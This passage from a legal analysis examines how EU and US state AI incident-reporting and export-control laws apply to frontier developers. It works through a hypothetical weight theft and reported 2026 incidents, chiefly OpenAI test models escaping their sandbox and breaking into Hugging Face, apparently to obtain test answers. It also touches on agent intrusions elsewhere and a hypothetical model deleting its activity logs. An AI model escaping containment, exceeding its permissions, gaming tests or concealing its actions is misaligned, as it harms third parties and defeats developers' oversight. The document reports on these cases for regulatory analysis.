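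The EU report contains most of what the state reports require. A company needs to add only why the event meets the state definition and whether it involved internal use. The Commission published a template for the EU report in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the company should state which it is at the top.

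New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident occurred "or" from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe one did. Letting the company choose the later date would leave the reasonable-belief test with little effect. Illinois has only the reasonable-belief test, so a company that sells in both states gains nothing by using the later date in New York.

California and New York make the ordinary report "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that an emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. But the notice goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, which will often not be Cal OES or DIGIT, so the company should send both the notice and the report. One notice to the right police force or public safety agency could satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states, since the rule is nearly identical in each.

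DIGIT's rule-making power extends to requiring further information after a critical safety incident, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

Cybersecurity, data-breach and securities laws may each require further reports of the same event, with their own forms and deadlines. The European Commission has proposed a single entry point where companies could file several EU cybersecurity and data-protection reports. It would leave the separate legal tests in place and would not cover reports to American states.

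### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

In June 2027, thieves steal the weights of the imagined company's model, which is on sale in Europe and the United States. The hours below run from the first alarm, and each day counts as 24 hours.

**Hour 0.** An automated alarm flags a large transfer from the server that stores the weights. It could be a faulty backup.

At **hour 20**, engineers confirm that an outsider has copied the weights. The Code's five-day period for reporting a cybersecurity breach starts, so the report is due at hour 140. A cautious company would count the five days from the alarm and aim to report by hour 120. The state reporting periods have not started, because the company knows of no injury.

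**At hour 60**, the thieves run the model without its safeguards and use it to break into the control system of a factory near Chicago. A machine starts without warning and breaks a worker's arm. The company does not know that any of this has happened.

**Hour 90.** The factory's investigators send the company files left behind by the intruders, containing part of the stolen weights. The intruders still control some of the machines. The company now has good reason to believe that the theft led to an injury, so the 72-hour clocks start in New York and Illinois. It has also discovered an imminent danger, which starts the 24-hour clock in all three states. If this counts as "discovering" the incident, California's 15 days start too.

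| Hour | What is due | What the company knows by then | What it may have to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | Emergency notice to the police or another suitable authority | Intruders can still operate machines at the factory | Which machines are at risk |
| 140 | Initial report to the AI Office | Thieves copied the weights and probably used them in an attack that injured a worker; a stolen staff password is the suspected way in | The start date and the way in |
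| 162 | Reports to DIGIT and both Illinois offices | The same, with stronger evidence linking the weights to the attack | The number of people injured |
| 450 | Report to Cal OES | The thieves got in through a contractor's account nine days before the alarm, and a second worker was hurt | Probably little |

The emergency notice is due first, followed by the report to the AI Office. The EU deadline of five days is longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but it expires 22 hours earlier because its clock started 70 hours earlier. If the company had learned of the injury before hour 68, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due before the EU one.

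A different target could change the order of the deadlines again. If the thieves had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a waterworks, the Code's two-day reporting period would have started at hour 90 and ended at hour 138, two hours before the deadline for reporting the theft itself.

By hour 300, the investigators have found the contractor's account and the second injured worker. The company must include both in its next update to the AI Office, due within four weeks of the initial report. The state laws permit an amended report but don't require one. The company should still file one in each state, or New York and Illinois will have a description of the theft that the AI Office knows is wrong.

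If the thieves had instead taken an unreleased model, the company could dispute whether the EU duty applied. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* suggests that it would, because it refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". The state duties would be the same as for a released model.

### One record, several filings

The timeline suggests a process with four parts.

The company starts a single record of the facts at the first alarm. Each entry gives the time, the source, and whether the fact is confirmed, suspected or unknown. The record must also show when staff learned each fact, because every reporting deadline depends on what the company knew. The Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, so the company should keep the record for at least that long.

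Staff then check the facts against every definition, and check again whenever something important changes. At hour 20 the theft met only the EU definition. A company that classified it as "EU only" then and never checked again would have missed the deadlines that started at hour 90.

Next, the company works out which report is due first. If the clock under law *i* starts at time *s*ᵢ and runs for a period *d*ᵢ, the report is due at *s*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ, and the company plans around the earliest of these times. The shortest period may not end first, because the clocks can start at different times. In the example, the ordinary reports are due at 20 + 120 = 140 for the AI Office, 90 + 72 = 162 for New York and Illinois, and 90 + 360 = 450 for California.

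Finally, the company drafts one core account by the earliest deadline and files it separately with each office whose definition the incident meets, adding whatever that office requires. By hour 140, it would have filed with all five offices. The company should send the emergency notice without waiting for this account, since the police need to know about the machines, not the company's security history.

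Filing early in California is the better choice, even though the state's deadline leaves the company almost 13 more days and a later report would contain fewer mistakes. The company must draft the account for the other offices anyway, and it would have to amend those reports whether or not it had filed in California. DIGIT can also pass incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, so if the company waits, Cal OES might first hear of the theft from New York.

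### Won't early reports contain errors?

At hour 140 the company still suspects the wrong point of entry and has counted one injured worker when there are two. The Code allows for such errors by asking for information to the best of the company's knowledge. If a required fact is missing, the company records that it is missing. The Code also treats a report as no admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

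The state laws are less explicit about incomplete reports, but they require so little information that a company can usually avoid guessing. "An outsider copied the weights, and we are investigating how" is a sufficient description for DIGIT and will still be true after the investigators find the contractor's account. If the company names a suspected cause and is wrong, the states' exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect it, provided it labelled the cause as a suspicion.

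A report can also be too cautious. After OpenAI filed its report on the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. A company can be vague about a cause it does not know, but it should be precise about what it has decided to do. In the example, the first report should state exactly which servers the company has disconnected, which passwords it has changed and when it will finish checking the rest.

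### Will regulators receive too many reports?

The state definition makes this unlikely for American offices. Most reportable events involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and few companies train models above 10^26 operations. California judged that even the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face fell below its threshold.

The danger of excessive reporting is greater in the EU. A model with hundreds of millions of users could contribute indirectly to many cases of serious harm to health, which the Code says can be mental as well as physical. A developer that reported every suspected case could overwhelm the AI Office. But the Code's chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. The Code also lets a company add similar incidents to an earlier report if they occur within the reporting period and the company still meets the first incident's deadline.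 It requires less detail for less severe incidents.

The process above should not make the problem worse, because the company checks an incident against every definition but files only where one is met or plausibly met. Where it does not file, it should record why. If a regulator later disagrees, the record will at least show that the company considered the question at the time.

The wiki case gives more reason to worry about missing reports. OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office both missed what OpenAI's agents were doing, and outside researchers detected it. A reporting deadline does not help if the developer has not noticed the incident. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other businesses how to report them. The three states also accept reports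 from the public.

### When does a company know enough to start the clock?

In California's law, "discovering" an incident could mean finding the first strong evidence or getting final confirmation. In the example, if forensic tests proved the link between the theft and the injury only at hour 200, the company could argue that California's deadline was hour 560 instead of hour 450. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument because their test concerns the facts a company has learned. A company that has strong evidence cannot delay the deadline by putting off its conclusion.

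For thefts and injuries, the company can solve most of this by starting the clock for every law at the earliest defensible time. In the example, it would start the state clocks at hour 90 rather than hour 200. This leaves less time to investigate, but the company no longer has to predict how a court would read "discovering".

That rule works less well for a model that deceives its developer. The state definition requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a single log entry is unlikely to show that. An engineer might notice on Monday that a model had deleted part of its activity record, find a similar case on Thursday, and need three more weeks to rule out a software fault. A regulator could later decide that the deadline started running at any of several points. The company should decide in advance what will start the deadline, for example by treating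 the second unexplained case as enough for a reasonable belief. It should then file a short report while it continues to investigate.

The statutes also do not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see the evidence days before the legal department hears about it, and a regulator could argue that the company knew from the start. Under a 72-hour deadline, a two-day delay in telling the lawyers would then leave one day to file. According to TNW, Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. To protect itself, the imagined company should require staff to pass on any suspected incident within a few hours and should always have someone on duty with the authority to file, including at weekends.

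## How did the laws apply to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office. California took the view that SB 53 required no report, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

### What happened

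OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped, reached the internet and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company.

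Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The hack injured nobody. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, it was still unclear whether the models had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

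### Was the harm serious enough for the AI Act?

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the hack. Whether OpenAI was required to do so is less certain. The hack caused no death, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The remaining possible grounds for a duty to report are "serious harm to property" and, if the models took personal data, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

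The Act does not define serious harm to property. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, temporarily lost control of some of its production systems and had to bear the cost of investigating and repairing them. But the financial loss seems to have been limited, and it is unsettled whether copied or altered data counts as property.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a category that fits the incident better, the "serious cybersecurity breach". OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest, so its report was due no later than 26 July if the incident counted as such a breach, or 5 August if it counted as harm to property. But OpenAI could have argued, as a developer could after a theft of weights that harms nobody, that it had to report only if the breach also caused one of the harms in the Act.

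Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. For example, a similar attack that a victim blocked within minutes would cause far less harm but reveal just as much about the model.

The Code partly covers such cases through several measures that also apply to "near misses", a category that the Act lacks, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, a signatory must reassess its safety framework. Near misses can also require an update to the model report. The AI Office might therefore learn of a blocked attack from a revised document, though much later than it would from an incident report.

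### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates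 worldwide and had customers in the EU who were affected by the incident. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison shows why a legislature might want the law to apply, but it does not fit the Act's wording well. OpenAI had not supplied its unreleased model to anyone, so it had not placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense. An accidental escape is also hard to describe as a test in real-world conditions, because nobody planned such a test.

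The Commission also made a broader argument, telling Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is easier to defend for a model that the developer later sells, because the duties would then also cover the period before the sale. The argument is weaker for a research model that never goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

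The AI Office may not need either argument for the Hugging Face hack. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that this model has been released and is available in Europe. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, so the model was on sale by the time OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack.

OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the damage, as it has already said, according to TNW. That reply does not seem decisive, because the Act covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so a released model that only contributed could be enough. OpenAI could also reply that customers cannot use GPT-5.6 Sol with the safety filters off. That does not seem decisive either, because turning off the filters does not obviously make it a different model. The AI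 Office's case would be much weaker if every model involved had been unreleased.

### Why California required no report

SB 53 also covers internal use, so the hack was not excluded just because one of the models was unreleased. Assuming that at least one of the models exceeded the state's compute threshold, the obstacle to applying the law was its definition of a critical safety incident.

Three of the four categories, covering access to model weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control, require a death, an injury or far more damage than the hack caused. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models when they left the test environment. If the models had then entered a hospital's network and a patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

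The fourth category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the legal research organisation LawAI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine whether the hack meets each of the category's requirements.

The first requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts do not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

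The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could complete hacking tasks in a closed environment, not whether they would escape or deceive it. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly than it is worded, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because a hack with limited losses and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. That may be too cautious. The state definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the hack showed that OpenAI's models could carry one out from start to finish. An event can reveal a greater risk of a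 billion-dollar attack even if its own losses are small. If a court accepted this, the main question would be whether the models deceived OpenAI.

Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper problem with the category. A regulator often needs a detailed report to judge whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the law requires a report only if the answer is yes. The developer makes that judgement first and has little reason to report when in doubt.

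California would have learned little even from a report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the state's short form could leave unanswered, including how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents. KQED also notes that reporting to Cal OES is not the same as telling the public.

Cal OES could still learn of the hack through the summaries OpenAI must regularly send it, which cover the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. A serious assessment after July would be expected to discuss the escape, but the summaries do not have to describe each incident.

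New York and Illinois use the same four categories. An identical hack in January 2027, after both laws take effect, would probably go unreported there too. Four state offices would then have a right to incident reports, up from one, but none of them would necessarily hear about the hack.

### One report can satisfy laws that disagree

The AI Office read EU law as requiring OpenAI to report the hack, while California law allowed OpenAI either to report it or to stay silent. OpenAI therefore complied with both by notifying the AI Office. The two laws diverged, in the sense used for the other duties, but did not conflict.

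OpenAI also did not contradict itself by treating the hack as reportable in the EU but not in California, because the EU test is "serious harm to property" and the California test is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI could file one and later argue that the EU AI Act did not cover its unreleased model.

The authorities bore the practical consequences of the divergence. KQED cites OpenAI's statement that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but of the offices that receive incident reports under frontier AI laws, only the AI Office is known to have received one. A company that applied California's definition in every jurisdiction could have concluded that it owed no report to anyone.

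### Who learned of similar incidents?

The Hugging Face hack was one of several incidents that came to light in 2026, and companies disclosed them in very different ways.

| Incident | How the public learned | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Incident report |
| Anthropic model at three outside organisations, summer | Anthropic, days after OpenAI's disclosure | Documents that Anthropic supplied voluntarily |
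| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, May | Outside researchers, in September | No incident report |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, spring | Outside researchers, by early September | Incident report, according to the Commission's spokesperson |

In May, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, suspended new registrations because of what looked like a malicious attack (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). In September, outside researchers traced the activity to OpenAI's agents and said OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

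A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report about RubyGems. Soares says the AI Act required one, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The facts are also in dispute. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. On OpenAI's account, the harm was mainly disruption for the maintainers, but the case looks more like the Hugging Face incident if the researchers are right.

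Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki case. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. But on 7 September TNW, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed on the record that a report had arrived. Regnier's statement is the better evidence. It also makes OpenAI's choices harder to explain, because OpenAI seems to have reported a case with little visible damage but not one that forced another organisation to suspend a service. Hennis argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls far short of serious harm to property.

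None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the deception category could make them reportable in California. Another case shows how poorly that category fits. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model had treated the credentials it used as within the scope of the test. A model that makes a mistake about its permissions has not deceived anyone, even if it causes the same damage as one that hides its actions.

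Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents also includes access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Commission's theory about escaped models depends on an effect on the EU market, so even under that theory the AI Act would probably not apply if an unreleased model entered an Australian health portal and affected no one in Europe. California's definition does not depend on where the victim is, but it would require an injury or deception.

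### From voluntary documents to possible EU investigations

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's hacks. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) and Bot Mutiny, both citing Euronews, report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. A company that files an incident report or volunteers documents may therefore still face formal requests from the AI Office.

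According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents matters most for reporting, because an answer covers incidents that the company had decided not to report. Leaving one out could itself lead to a fine.

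*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would let the Commission avoid the argument about serious harm to property, because the duty to assess and reduce risks does not depend on how much damage a model has done. The Commission would still have to deal with the research exemption. OpenAI could also object to a fine for the July hack itself, because the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August. That objection would be weaker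 against a fine for safeguards that were still inadequate after that date.

Fines may be easier to use here than the Commission's other powers. In September, Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But withdrawal from sale has no effect on a model that was never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another one. He suggested that regulators specify what safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

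American authorities have turned to older laws. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the hack under California's computer crime law.

### Would amendments bring the laws closer together?

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models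 that get around a developer's own security. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether the legislature could act in time.

OpenAI presented the change mainly as a way to cover models before release. SB 53 already covers them in several respects, so the new definition of an incident would matter more. It would depend on whether a model could get past someone else's security rather than whether anyone was hurt.

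Arnold and Llerena would go further and require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. They also want reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or that expose failures of safety and security. They would leave the details to a regulator with rulemaking power, because the events worth reporting will change as people learn more about the technology. The table applies both proposals to the known cases.

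| Incident | Current state definition | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to California | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Depends on the disputed facts | Probably |
| German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

OpenAI's version would cover the incident that embarrassed it most but leave out the wiki, where its agents behaved in ways nobody intended but are not known to have taken confidential information. The narrower test has some merit, because companies could apply it more easily than one based on deception and Cal OES would receive fewer trivial reports. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the wiki case, and a regulator would want to know about such a failure.

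OpenAI has published its own framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislatures should expand the current laws so that the public hears about the next incident no matter which company causes it.

Under either proposal, both California and the EU would require a report on the Hugging Face hack, but their reporting triggers would still differ. The AI Act's trigger requires harm, while OpenAI's wording covers conduct that "could" compromise information, so a blocked attack might become reportable in California but not in the EU. Neither proposal would address the case where a chatbot's medical advice contributes to a single death, which may be reportable only in the EU.

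If California acted alone, it would also give up the definition it now shares with New York and Illinois. Developers would then have to check an incident against three definitions instead of two: the EU's, California's, and the one New York and Illinois still shared. The extra check would take little time compared with investigating a hack and wouldn't create contradictory duties, but the states could avoid it by adopting the same amendment. New York might be able to act without its legislature, because its new AI office can add reporting requirements by rule, though a court would have to decide how far that power extends beyond the statute's definition of an incident.

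Broader reporting triggers need not create much more paperwork. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice while containing an incident and a fuller account afterwards, or include less urgent events in periodic reports. That would fit the EU's sequence of an initial report, updates and a final report. OpenAI could then have sent the same first account of the Hugging Face hack to the EU and Californian authorities, even if they disagreed about why it was reportable.

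## Can US export controls forbid what the EU AI Act requires?

Export controls can forbid a company to share something with foreigners at all, whereas California's law left OpenAI free to report the Hugging Face hack to Brussels. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models. The AI Act lets EU officials demand access to such models, so EU law could require a developer to give access that US law forbids. This is the strongest candidate for a genuine conflict among the rules that apply to frontier developers. No conflict arose in 2026, because the US order ended before the EU's power to demand access took effect.

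### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's enforcement powers increase in stages, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require technical documentation, model reports and other information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model.

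To evaluate a model, the office can request access through an application programming interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. An API lets testers send prompts and read the answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. Source code reveals part of the technology itself. EU law treats both as ways to examine a model, but export law has traditionally treated them very differently.

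Under Article 101 of the Act, refusing documents or access carries the general maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, not the 1 per cent or €7.5 million that Christoph gives. For the imagined company, that means a fine of up to $120 million instead of $40 million.

A developer doesn't have to give the EU's AI Office access to its model until the office requests it. Before making a request, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If US export controls might restrict access, the developer could raise the problem then, before a formal request sets a deadline.

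### The order of 12 June 2026

In early June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as essentially Anthropic's Mythos model with added guardrails. Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to act. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone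 because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time.

The letter gave no reason, but both sides soon described the dispute in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

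Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately and confidentially impose a licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner.

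Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department's export regulations allow the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

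The second provision is a poor basis for a worldwide order. Every foreign person would have needed a licence regardless of country or purpose, including a hospital in Copenhagen as well as a laboratory in Beijing. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some support to the fear of foreign military use, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad.

The dispute over the first provision was about procedure. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the statute describes. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July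 that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled chip designs to a Dutch colleague counts as exporting them to the Netherlands.

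It is much less clear that a company exports anything when a Dutch customer asks its model a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes between a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit export control law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy, but an API customer never receives them. Some outputs might also qualify, such as working attack code, which could contain information needed to develop a controlled cyber tool. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but not obviously a ban on harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

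The case against treating access as an export is strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's replies, not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

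BIS had taken a similar position on cloud software. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies relied on for the view that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to certain technology. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power.

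The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Large-scale access can therefore let others copy some of a model's abilities even if the weights stay in California. But this argument better supports limits on bulk use, or on users in particular countries, than a ban on every foreign user.

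Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note by the company's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge has therefore decided whether the order was lawful, and a developer that ignored a similar one would take a serious risk.

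### How the order ended and what remained in December

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The exemption therefore covered a French engineer at an approved American power company but not a French official at the AI Office. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

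He ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved partners, but the June order no longer required Anthropic to seek a licence for foreign partners.

As of December 2026, no publicly known American order prevents a developer from giving the AI Office API access to a model. BIS's main new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had extended export controls to model weights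 but which BIS never enforced.

The Commerce Department could still issue a new order. No court had rejected its view of remote access when it withdrew the June restrictions, so lawyers at Spencer Fane called the outcome a *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). "Is informed" letters are confidential, so another developer could be subject to one without the public knowing.

The US government can also restrict access without a formal order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* and Mayer Brown report that, on the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Such a request cannot create a genuine conflict, because a company may lawfully refuse it. A developer that denied the AI Office access only because of such a request could not claim that American law required the denial.

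### Europe's long wait for Mythos

The EU had sought access to Anthropic's models for some time before the June order. As of May, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, talks between Anthropic and the AI Office had not produced access to Mythos. The company had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the AI Office's new powers would let it secure access from August if necessary.

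OpenAI, by contrast, offered access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks with the Commission, made the offer in writing and presented it as a way to help Europe defend its institutions and infrastructure. The offer also gave OpenAI a chance to look more cooperative than its main rival.

Anthropic agreed in early June to give ENISA access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The US order followed within days. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order had cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept access to a preview version. However, ENISA may never have had working access. On 1 July, the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had not yet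 led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

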